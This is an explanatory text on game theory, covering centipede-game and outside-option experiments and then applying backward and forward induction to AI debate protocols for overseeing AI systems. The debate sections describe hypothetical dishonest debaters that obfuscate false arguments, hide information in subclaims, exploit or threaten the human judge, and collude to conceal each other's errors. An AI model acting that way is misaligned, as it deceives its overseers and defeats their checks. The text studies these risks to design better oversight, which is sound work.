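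To test whether these players could reason backwards, Levitt and colleagues had the same pairs play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because whatever her opponent adds leaves her between 1 and 9 short of 100. By the same argument, 80, 70 and every other multiple of ten are winning totals, so the second player can win from the start. In 57.3% of the pairs, one player brought the total to 10 and made no mistake after that. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 12.6% of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity.

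Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at turn 1. Two of the fifteen reached turn 6, and both went on. An inability to reason backwards cannot explain why these players didn't stop. The race is a limited test, however, because a player has to work out which totals win but doesn't have to predict what a rational opponent will do. She can solve the race and still doubt that a stranger will stop at turn 2.

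The gap between 69% and 3.9% is hard to explain. Levitt and colleagues point out that cooperation is common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree on draws or share prizes. One grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust this opponent. But if these habits are common among chess players, Palacios-Huerta and Volij's participants probably had them too. The races also made little difference, since only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game before the races stopped at turn 1. Skill at chess is evidently not enough to predict play, and neither result favours backward induction over EFR.

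### Separating altruism from mistakes and beliefs

In the usual centipede game, continuing increases the total payoff, so an altruist and someone who expects her opponent to continue may behave alike. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, kept the total constant, so players could not increase it by continuing. Stopping at once was also the fair outcome. Fewer than half of the first games ended that way, though play moved closer to the prediction with experience. A wish to increase the total therefore cannot fully explain why players continue. Experience may also matter when the total grows. McKelvey and Palfrey had seen little learning, but *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), which used ten rounds per treatment, reports that play unravelled towards immediate stopping.

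Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games in which the players' combined payoff rises, stays constant, falls, or changes direction, so that rival explanations predict different choices. Participants chose a plan for every game and did not learn anyone else's choices until the end. In most of the games, only about 10% chose to stop at their first turn. Iriberri and colleagues then estimated how many participants each explanation fitted best. Two explanations accounted for most of the choices that departed from backward induction.

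The first is level-k reasoning, in which a level-1 player gives her best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, a level-2 player gives her best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the six-turn game above, suppose the second player is equally likely to stop at turn 2, turn 4, turn 6 or never. The first player then expects $4 from stopping at turn 1, $12.50 from planning to stop at turn 3, $34.50 from planning to stop at turn 5 and $74.50 from never stopping, so a level-1 first player never stops. By the same calculation, a level-1 second player stops at turn 6. A level-2 first player therefore stops at turn 5, and a level-3 second player stops at turn 4. A first player must reach level 6 before she stops at turn 1.

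The other explanation is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, expect others to make them too, and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Iriberri and colleagues found that this model and level-k reasoning fitted different people. The combined model also predicted choices in games they had left out of the estimation. Altruism, dislike of inequality and similar preferences explained very little.

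The last finding seems to conflict with the behavior of the chess players who gave up $64 at turn 6, but the experiments differ. The chess players faced one partner, saw each move and could reward a partner who had just been generous to them. Iriberri and colleagues also note that Paul Healy, who found a role for social preferences in 2017, used only games with a growing total, where altruism may have its greatest effect. In their own experiment, people chose much as backward induction predicts when the total was constant or falling. An analyst should therefore be most cautious about assuming selfish payoffs when cooperation would make the total much larger.

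### Experiments with an outside option

To compare backward and forward reasoning, an experimenter needs a game like the coordination game with an outside option. In that game, EFR predicts that Ann gives up 2 to enter and that she and Bob reach (3, 1) by playing up and left. Backward rationalizability also allows Ann to stay out and allows Bob either reply. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2024) reanalysed three experiments with games of this kind.

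Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had participants play 22 rounds, switching roles and partners, and the results below come from the last 11. Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel (2016) had 154 students play 50 rounds in fixed roles. In their game, staying out gave the first player 7, and the outcome corresponding to down and right gave both players 6. Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini (2016) had 230 participants. In their game, staying out gave both players 7, the two ways of coordinating gave (10, 5) and (5, 10), and a mismatch gave both 0.

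| Experiment | First player stays out | First player enters and aims for her best ending | Second player replies as EFR predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 20% | 78% | 92% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88% | 2% | 57% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62% | 36% | 78% |

The remaining first players entered and then made the choice that could never give them as much as staying out. Only they contradict backward rationalizability, which therefore fits at least 90% of first players in each experiment and every second player. But a concept that excludes less will be right more often, so a fair comparison subtracts the share of choices that would fit by chance. A first player can stay out, enter for her best ending, or enter for the other one. If she chose among these three at random, she would satisfy EFR one third of the time and backward rationalizability two thirds of the time.

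With this correction, EFR does 45 percentage points better than chance for first players in the 1993 experiment, 31 points worse in Balkenborg and Nagel's, and 3 points better in Evdokimov and Rustichini's. Backward rationalizability does 23 to 32 points better than chance in all three. For second players, backward rationalizability excludes neither reply, so it cannot do better than chance, while EFR does 42, 7 and 28 points better, respectively. EFR is thus more useful for predicting how second players respond to entry than whether first players enter.

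Whether a second player did well to reason this way depended on what entrants aimed for. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment, the reply that EFR predicts was best for the second player if more than two thirds of entrants aimed for 10, and about 95% did. In Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment, only about one entrant in five aimed for her best ending. Most made a choice that EFR deletes in its first round, so a second player who assumed they were rational would usually have been wrong.

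First players may also have had good reason to stay out. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's game, 78% of second players would have given an entrant the reply she wanted, so entering and aiming for 10 was worth 7.8 on average, only slightly more than the certain 7 from staying out. Entering also carried a 22% chance of getting nothing. First players received no feedback about second players, so they could not learn that entering had the higher average payoff. In Balkenborg and Nagel's game, an equal division of 6 each was an obvious outcome to expect after entry, and anyone who expected it would have preferred the 7 from staying out.

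A high rate of "correct" replies doesn't prove forward induction either, since the second player might give way simply because the other player moved first, without considering what she turned down. An experimenter can check this by making the outside option worth less than either way of coordinating. Entry is then no evidence of the first player's plan, so if second players still give way, forward induction is not the reason. Cooper and colleagues, who found limited support for forward induction, included such a game. In 2005 Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller considered the same explanation, which they called a "pseudo" first-mover advantage, in games where a player can first publicly burn some of her own money.

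### Changing the past but not the future

Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, tested forward induction in games without hidden moves. Fifty students at the University of Groningen each played eight rounds of six different games against a computer. One of the games has the same structure as the four-move game used for the calculations, with the computer in Ann's role and the participant in Bob's. If the computer goes on at its first turn, backward induction predicts that the participant will stop, and EFR predicts that he will go on.

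The participants knew that the computer always played a best reply to some plan they might have, and that it did not learn from earlier games. Its first move was therefore always part of a rational plan and never a mistake, which should have made forward induction easier than against a person. The experimenters showed the games as marbles falling through trapdoors and changed the layout from round to round so that participants would not recognise a game and repeat their earlier choice.

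A comparison of two games at first seemed to support EFR. The second game swapped the computer's payoffs from stopping at its first and second turns, and EFR no longer predicted that the participant would continue. As expected under EFR, 42 of the 50 participants continued at least as often in the original game as in the altered one.

Swapping the payoffs, however, changed both the payoff the computer had turned down and the payoff it could get by stopping at its second turn. In the original game, it could stop there for 2 or go on for a chance at 4. In the altered game, it could stop there for 3. A participant who thought the computer might gamble would therefore expect it to do so more readily in the original game. One participant explained that the computer would take a chance on 4 or 1, which he valued at 2.5, over a certain 2. This reasoning leads to the same choices as EFR but ignores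 the computer's first move.

A third game removed the computer's first move and left everything after it unchanged. Backward induction predicts the same choice with or without that move. EFR predicts that the participant will go on in the full game and stop in the shortened one, because there the computer has given nothing up. Only 6 of the 50 participants went on more often in the full game, 4 of them only slightly, while 24 went on more often in the shortened one. In a similar pair of games with a relevant tie, EFR requires going on in the full game and allows either move in the shortened one. In that pair, 12 participants went on more often in the full game and 17 in the shortened one.

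This is stronger evidence than the comparison with swapped payoffs because the two games differ only in their past. It suggests that few participants drew the inference that EFR depends on. Many may have stopped thinking about the computer's first moves after seeing it continue so often, and people might try harder to explain a surprising move by another person. The result still shows how easily researchers can mistake participants' beliefs about the opponent's next choice for conclusions drawn from her last one.

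### Level-k reasoning in game trees

Level-k reasoning describes many centipede players better than backward induction does. Schipper and Zhou propose a version called strong level-k, which specifies how such a player interprets a surprise. She assumes that her opponent is at the highest level below her own that fits what she has seen. If no level fits, she returns to her starting belief, which is usually that the opponent chooses at random. Strong level-k thus applies EFR's rule for explaining surprises to players who start with one particular belief and reason only a limited number of steps.

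In backward level-k, which Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su used for centipede games in 2013, a player expects her opponent to play the rest of the game like someone one level below her, whatever has happened so far. Backward level-k is related to backward rationalizability in the same way that strong level-k is related to EFR.

The starting belief can change the prediction. In the coordination game, suppose each player starts out believing that the other chooses each action with probability one half. A level-1 Ann expects 1.5 from entering and playing up, so she stays out for 2. A level-1 Bob expects 1.5 from right and 0.5 from left, so he chooses right. A level-2 Bob who sees Ann enter cannot explain her move as level-1 play, so he goes back to the starting belief and again chooses right. A level-2 Ann expects this and stays out. Under strong level-k, Ann stays out and Bob chooses right at every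 higher level too, whereas under EFR she enters and he chooses left.

If staying out is worth 1.4 instead of 2, a level-1 Ann enters and plays up. A level-2 Bob can explain her entry, so he chooses left. From level 3 onwards, Ann enters too, and strong level-k agrees with EFR. The strong level-k prediction changes when staying out is worth 1.5, while the EFR prediction is the same for any value between 1 and 3. An analyst who uses strong level-k therefore needs to know the payoffs in this game more precisely than one who uses EFR.

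The reanalysed experiments support the random starting belief for first players but not for second players. In Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment, strong level-k predicts that the first player stays out, as 88% did, but only 43% of second players chose the reply it predicts. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment, the figures are 62% and 22%. Schipper and Zhou suggest that it is natural to treat every choice as equally likely before seeing an opponent move, but not just after watching the opponent enter.

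They also estimate that only 8% of second players in the 1993 experiment did not use forward induction, because the other 92% gave the reply it requires. The true share is probably higher, since a second player could give the same reply by expecting an entrant to aim for the larger prize, without considering the option she turned down. Backward level-k can also produce the forward-induction choice without any inference from past moves. In the coordination game, a level-1 Ann would play up if she entered, so a level-2 Bob chooses left, and a level-3 Ann enters because she expects left.

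Level-k models get much of their precision from assumptions the analyst has to make in advance. Schipper and Zhou prove that, in simultaneous games, every rationalizable action is a level-1 choice under some starting belief. An analyst who picks the belief after seeing the data can therefore fit almost anything that rationalizability allows. In some games, predictions cycle as the level rises instead of settling down, so the analyst also has to know how many steps of reasoning people take. Without earlier data on similar players, she has little basis for choosing the starting belief or the level.

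### Language models as players

Language models can also play sequential games, but a model may be able to solve a game when asked and still play it differently. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) measured only the ability to solve problems. It gave 14 models, ranging from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, multiple-choice questions on economic reasoning, including backward induction and subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each question had a single correct answer.

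GPT-4 Turbo did best overall, but it did no better than random guessing on questions at least as hard as finding a best reply to an opponent's action. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing at all. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Even a perfect score on such questions would not show how a model responds to a surprising move. To test that, an experimenter could use Ghosh and colleagues' method of comparing a full game with one that starts after the surprise. She would have to disguise the games, since the model may have seen the centipede game and its textbook solution in training. She would also have to check whether the model tries to maximize its payoffs, because writing them into a prompt does not guarantee that it will. A simple check is to give it the last move of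 a game, where beliefs about the opponent don't matter, and see whether it takes the higher payoff.

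## Applying the checks to debate between AI systems

The court in the pricing example could not verify a good's quality, so the designer tried to make lying unprofitable. People who train AI systems face a similar problem when a system's work becomes too complex to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the one with the better case. The debate's rules are a mechanism, and the designer wants truthful answers to win.

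### The debate game

In the original game, Ann and Bob are the two AI systems.

1. Both see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each debater tries to maximize their own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Ann says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Ann objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A complete case for either answer would cover every point and counterpoint, but a debate follows one line of argument, so the judge has to understand only that line.

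The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium. They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though it may need an enormous number of steps.

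For example, Ann may state how many prime numbers there are below a million, along with the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Ann splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know which half is wrong.

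*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the proposal as a formal game. Both debaters see the true state of the world and choose their answers simultaneously. They then argue publicly, one statement at a time. The judge makes one check of her own and divides the reward between the debaters.

Debate has two stages, which need different checks. The debaters first choose their answers in a one-shot simultaneous game, where the payoffs are what each pair of answers would lead to in the argument. Once the answers are fixed, the argument is a zero-sum game with perfect information.

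### Who wins an open argument

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each debater has only two possible payoffs, even in a debate with thousands of endings. Such a debate therefore fails the check for relevant ties almost everywhere. In the small example below, Ann's answer is correct.

| How the argument ends | Winner |
|---|---|
| Ann gives a sound argument | Ann |
| Ann gives a flawed argument, Bob names the flaw | Bob |
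| Ann gives a flawed argument, Bob raises a weak objection, Ann answers it | Ann |
| Ann gives a flawed argument, Bob raises a weak objection, Ann concedes | Bob |

At her last turn, Ann would answer the weak objection. Bob would therefore name the flaw, so Ann gives the sound argument and wins.

The same reasoning determines the winner of any finite open argument. Every ending has a winner. Take any earlier point, and suppose we know who would win from each point that could come next. If the debater whose turn it is can move to a point from which she would win, she does so. If she can't, she loses no matter what she says. Either way, we know who wins from this point too, so we can work back to the start by induction. If the judge awards graded scores instead of wins, the same argument determines the score.

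A tie can give a debater several equally good moves, but it doesn't change which debater is predicted to win, because two endings of a zero-sum game that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other. In the earlier game with a relevant tie, Bob's indifference mattered only because one of his moves gave Ann 3 and the other gave her 0.

Backward rationalizability gives the same winner, because at every point its players expect rational play from then on. EFR does too, since Catonini's result that every EFR outcome is backward-rationalizable applies here. Weak rationalizability does not, because Bob may start out certain that Ann will give the sound argument and, if she gives the flawed one, decide that she is irrational and would concede. The weak objection then seems as good to him as naming the flaw. Ann may expect a weak objection and give the flawed argument, since she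 thinks she will win with either argument. If Bob names the flaw after all, she loses a debate she could have won for certain with the sound argument.

### Winning and being right

A predictable winner is useful to the judge only if the winner is right. Kovařík and Carey study when the winner is right in a simple model called feature debate. Each argument truthfully reveals one fact, and the judge updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She can take in N facts from each debater, and she rewards the debaters according to how close their answers are to her final belief. If the true answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal them all and the true answer wins, but if it depends on even one more, the judge can end up completely wrong.

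Suppose a claim is true exactly when ten facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each an independent 50% chance. All ten do hold, but each debater can reveal only five facts. Ann, who defends the claim, reveals five of the ten. Bob, who argues that the claim is false, reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know whether the other five hold, and so gives the claim a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Backward induction correctly predicts that Bob will do better, even though his answer is wrong.

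The judge in this model ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. If she used forward induction, she would ask why Bob brought up only irrelevant facts. If any of the ten had been false, he could have ended the debate by revealing it, so she should conclude that all ten are true. But this inference requires that Bob can find a false fact if there is one.

A debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds fatal but has an obscure solution. The opponent must use one or more turns to explain the solution, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the main case.

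Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of speaking matters. If skilled debaters leave the judge at 40% when Ann speaks first and at 70% when Bob does, at least one of these beliefs is 15 or more points from the truth. But a small gap does not prove the judge is accurate, since in the example with ten facts the judge ends up at 3% in either order.

### Simultaneous choices

Now suppose Ann has room to document only one of two steps in her answer, and Bob has time to attack only one. They choose at the same time.

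| | Bob attacks step 1 | Bob attacks step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann documents step 1 | Ann wins | Bob wins |
| Ann documents step 2 | Bob wins | Ann wins |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. Each choice is a best reply to some expectation about the other debater, so rationalizability excludes nothing. Backward rationalizability and EFR exclude nothing either, because there are no earlier moves to learn from or later ones to foresee. All three therefore allow either debater to win, even if Ann's answer is correct.

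Nash equilibrium predicts that both debaters randomize evenly and each wins half the time. This assumes that each debater correctly anticipates the probabilities the other uses. The earlier result on doubts about who sees what does not apply here, because it requires an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

Simultaneous answers cause less trouble than this if the correct answer beats every wrong one in the argument that follows. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the debate is a draw if both debaters give the same one. Each debater then does better by giving the correct answer, whatever the opponent says, so it is the only rationalizable choice.

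This can fail when there are more wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer beats the wrong answers A, B and C, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A debater who is certain her opponent will say B is as sure to win with A as with the correct answer. Each wrong answer is a best reply to another wrong answer, so rationalizability keeps them all. Equilibrium excludes them, because a debater who sometimes gave a wrong answer would lose on average to one who always gave the correct answer.

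### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out a problem known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that both debaters know something is wrong but neither can find the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but Ann claims that it is. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. When Bob challenges an interval, she divides it again. To challenge the right interval each time, Bob would need to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for such numbers.

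The induction above shows that Bob has a winning line of play, but he can't find it. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that limited capacity can make a game with perfect information behave like one without it. Here Bob sees every move Ann makes, but he is in the same position as if she had hidden the factor and he had to guess where. With ten intervals at each of three stages, he would guess right once in a thousand times. The forward-induction judge would also go wrong, because Bob's failure to name a factor no longer suggests that there isn't one.

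### Three protocols

Researchers have proposed several debate protocols (sets of rules) to deal with this problem. In the three below, the judge gets one small question at a time, and the proofs mostly assume that her answers are correct.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Ann must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can go through the steps in about the time Ann took to produce them, so she can't hide an error from him.

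People do not always agree, so in another version Ann states how likely a person is to agree with each step. In a review of research on caffeine, for instance, she might leave out a study and say that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in it. Bob can challenge the figure, and the judge tests it by polling raters. Correct claims then win with probability at least 3/5, and incorrect ones with probability at most 2/5. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

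The number of human judgments needed does not depend on the argument's length, but it grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to small changes in those judgments. The protocol also requires an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end, and the hardest questions may not have one.

**Prover–estimator debate.** This protocol does not require Ann to write everything out or Bob to find the error.

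1. Ann breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Ann picks one whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At the last level, the judge's answer is compared with Bob's estimate.

Ann earns a reward whenever she correctly says in which direction Bob's estimates are off, and the rewards get larger towards the end. Suppose she has made one of ten subclaims false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be sure that one is false. Whichever subclaim Ann picks, his estimate will probably be only ten percentage points off, so she gains little.

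The protocol has two main conditions. Provability requires that Ann can correctly answer every subclaim her argument might lead to. Stability requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε, for some agreed number ρ. If stability fails, Ann may lose even when her argument is correct, but Bob can still beat an incorrect argument.

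Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every strategy Ann might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward close to what she deserves for her share of correct answers. Bob needs more computation than Ann, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's reply uses the correct answers, so nobody can run it in practice, and training would have to find the reply instead.

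The result concerns Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Ann commits to a strategy and Bob then replies optimally. If both conditions hold often enough, Ann answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. This requirement is demanding, since with ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, limiting wrong answers to 5% requires each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600. The protocol dates from 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

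**Block-sensitivity debate.** Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

1. Ann answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her list must imply her answer.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the list could change the answer. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Ann loses.
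3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.
4. At the last level, the judge checks Ann's answer to the remaining subclaim.

The second step calculates the fractional block sensitivity, which is the smallest total weight Bob can give the subclaims so that any set of errors large enough to change the answer has a weight of at least 1. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Ann's answer is wrong, the errors in her list must be enough to change it, so they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

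### The 99 papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers supports it. Ann says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and catches her with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. In 16 independent attempts, he would catch her at least once with probability above 99%. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

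Suppose instead that Ann says 50 papers support the claim. One false statement is now enough to change the majority, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding the false statement, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. If the limit is 4, Ann loses at once. She would pass with 66 papers but not with 65, because the sensitivity for 65 is 65/16, slightly above 4.

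This limit also hurts Ann when she is right. If 60 papers really support the claim, an honest count has a sensitivity of about 5.5, so she loses. If she exaggerates and says 66, Bob has only a 6/66 (9%) chance of catching her in a single attempt. Ann therefore does best by being honest only if she can find an honest breakdown that meets the limit. She might find one by grouping the evidence differently, but one may not exist.

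The number of attempts Bob needs also depends on the number of levels. With a limit of 4 at each of three levels, he catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64 per attempt, so 293 attempts are enough for 99% confidence. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking every statement would take almost a million judgments.

The same limits stop Ann from winning with the false claim about a prime number. If she divides the range into ten intervals, a factor in any one of them refutes her, so the sensitivity is 10 and she loses. If she divides it in two, the sensitivity is only 2, but for a 600-digit number she would need about 2,000 halvings to reach a single number, which a limit on the number of levels prevents.

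Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better. If every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, finding an error reliably takes on the order of ρ^d judgments. Arguments in which every step must hold, such as mathematical proofs, are therefore a poor fit for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer verify mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

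### A reply to each lie or one reply to all

The three guarantees differ in what an honest debater has to know about her opponent.

| Protocol | Guarantee | Does it depend on the opponent's strategy? | Questions covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient | The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, or always if human judgments don't vary | no | each one | an argument that a person could check in full |
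| Prover–estimator | Wrong answers lower Ann's average reward | Honest Ann's does not, but Bob's reply to a dishonest Ann does | on average | stability and provability |
| Block-sensitivity | Honest Ann always wins, and Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d per attempt | no | each one | a breakdown within the limit that Ann can answer correctly |

Matching pennies shows why it matters whether the reply depends on the opponent's strategy. If Ann always documents step 1, Bob wins by attacking step 2, and if she always documents step 2, he wins by attacking step 1. No single reply wins against both choices. So even if every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, Bob may not be able to prepare one reply that beats them all.

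Under prover–estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can change whenever Ann's does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Ann. If Bob falls behind, Ann may receive rewards for lies he hasn't yet learned to handle. Under block-sensitivity debate, Bob's method stays the same, which Li and colleagues expect will make training more stable, though they haven't tested this.

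A limit on average error is also weaker than a guarantee for each question. Ann can meet a 5% limit by answering 96% of questions correctly, even if the 4% she gets wrong include all the questions that matter most to the judge.

### Why a dominant strategy may not be enough

Honesty, which Li and colleagues describe as a dominant strategy for both debaters, is only weakly dominant, because lying can do equally well. Suppose Bob cannot tell whether Ann's list contains lies. He can pick a subclaim at random, as the protocol prescribes, or always pick the first one. If he always picks the first, a dishonest Ann can do as well as an honest one by making sure that the first subclaim is true.

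| | Bob picks at random | Bob always picks the first subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | Ann wins | Ann wins |
| Ann lies | Bob may catch her | Ann wins |

If Bob is certain that Ann is honest, he expects to lose whatever he does, so always picking the first subclaim is a best reply. If Ann is certain that he will do so, lying is a best reply too. Rationalizability therefore keeps both strategies. Backward rationalizability and EFR also keep them, because Bob sees nothing that contradicts his belief in Ann's honesty.

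Either of two further assumptions would exclude the lie. One is caution, since any chance that Bob picks at random makes honesty strictly better for Ann. The other is Nash equilibrium. If Ann sometimes lied, Bob would do better to pick at random, and then she would do better to be honest. The designer can avoid both assumptions by having ordinary software pick at random, at least if everyone agrees on how the subclaims determine the answer. Honesty is then strictly better for Ann, provided she cares only about winning and the judge makes no mistakes.

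### When the judge is wrong

A single mistaken verdict can change who wins the whole debate, because it changes the payoff at an ending. In the small example above, suppose the judge wrongly rejects Ann's sound argument. Ann then loses if she gives that argument, and she also loses if she gives the flawed one, because Bob names the flaw. Bob wins either way, although Ann's answer is correct.

Even rare random errors can be a problem when a debate relies on many repetitions. Suppose Ann has to win all 293 attempts in the three-level example, and the judge makes an independent mistake 1% of the time. An honest Ann would pass only about 5% of the time. The designer could count losses instead, because an honest Ann would lose about 1% of attempts, while an Ann with a wrong answer would lose at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart would take more judgments.

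Repetition does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. A dishonest Ann could then look for false subclaims that people reliably accept and build her argument from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random variation in human answers, but leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some set of questions. Kovařík and Carey add that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try to bribe or threaten her. A threat the debater could not carry out could still work if the judge believed it.

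### When debaters want more than to win

The designer can make the rewards zero-sum, but she can't verify that winning is the debaters' only objective. The question is how large a benefit other than winning would have to be to make lying worthwhile.

Let S be the difference between what winning and losing are worth to Ann. If she is honest, she wins for certain. If she lies, Bob catches her with probability c and she loses. Otherwise she wins and receives an additional benefit b, perhaps because people act on her false answer. Lying costs her cS on average and brings in (1 − c)b, so it pays if

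b > cS / (1 − c).

| Chance of catching Ann | Benefit needed to make lying pay |
|---|---|
| 1/64, one attempt with three levels | 1.6% of S |
| 17/66, one attempt with the 99 papers | 35% of S |
| 99%, after repeated attempts | 99 times S |

A single attempt therefore deters only a debater who cares about very little besides winning, while many attempts can deter one with much stronger outside motives. But this assumes that Ann loses the benefit if Bob catches her. If she gets it as soon as the judge reads her statement, she gains by lying whenever b is greater than cS, so even certain detection would not deter her if b were greater than S. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, in which debaters hide information in the subclaims.

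Ties also matter again when a debater cares about something besides winning. Suppose Ann's plan is better than Bob's but contains a hidden feature that she values and that the judge would remove if told about it. The judge will declare Ann the winner whether or not Bob mentions the feature, so Bob is indifferent. His choice matters to Ann, but none of the solution concepts predicts it.

If both debaters have other motives, they may help each other. Kovařík and Carey warn that, without zero-sum rewards, each may keep quiet about the other's errors in return for the same favour. Irving and colleagues argued that repeated debates would not change optimal play, but they also assumed zero-sum payoffs. As with the fragile truth-telling mechanisms, the prediction of honesty holds only for the payoffs the designer has modelled.

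### When refutations take too long to find

Backward induction assumes that players can work out the consequences of every move. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) studies players who must search for replies against a clock. The models come from chess but also apply to a timed debate.

In one example, Ann can choose a safe move worth 0 or a risky one. One possible reply to the risky move gives her −1, and all the others give her 1. The safe move is her backward-induction choice. But if she examines the replies in order and the one that gives her −1 comes last, she may run out of time before she has any reason to think the risky move is bad.

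Suppose there are 100 possible replies and each player can examine ten a minute, in the same order. Ann has five minutes to move. Bob also thinks during that time, then has one more minute to answer. Whenever Ann moves, Bob will have examined ten more replies than she has by the time he answers, and she can't rule out that one of those ten refutes her move. To be sure, she would need ten minutes, enough to examine all 100 replies. Seven gives a general condition for when such a player can be sure of her move in time.

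Limited time can also let a refutable attack succeed. Suppose Ann needs four units of analysis to prepare an attack and completes two a minute. Bob needs four units to prepare a defence and completes one a minute, both during her turn and in the one minute he has to reply. If she attacks after two minutes, he can complete only three units before his time runs out, and she wins. If she waits another minute, he can complete all four and defend himself. With one more minute to reply, he could defend himself whenever she attacked.

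A debate designer therefore has to ask whether a refutation exists and whether the opponent can find it in time. The three protocols reduce Bob's search in different ways. Doubly-efficient debate gives him a complete list of steps to check, prover–estimator debate requires only probabilities from him, and block-sensitivity debate lets him pick at random. All three still need an honest Ann who can produce a suitable argument, and the last two also need her to know the answers to its subclaims.

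### Experiments with language models

The papers that introduced these three protocols prove theorems and report no experiments with language-model debaters. Li and colleagues' most recent example of debate-like training is DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 project on mathematical reasoning by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, in which one model criticized a proof and another criticized the criticism. This shows that developers can use such a format in large-scale training. But better proofs would not show that the models had reached an equilibrium, because the critics might still fail to catch a false proof they had never seen.

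Earlier experiments tested more directly whether debate helps a judge. Li and colleagues cite work by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and by Zachary Kenton, Akbir Khan and their colleagues in 2024, and conclude that debate gave some limited language-model judges a more accurate view of other models' answers. The 2018 paper had reported a similar gain in a much simpler setting, where the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debating programs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

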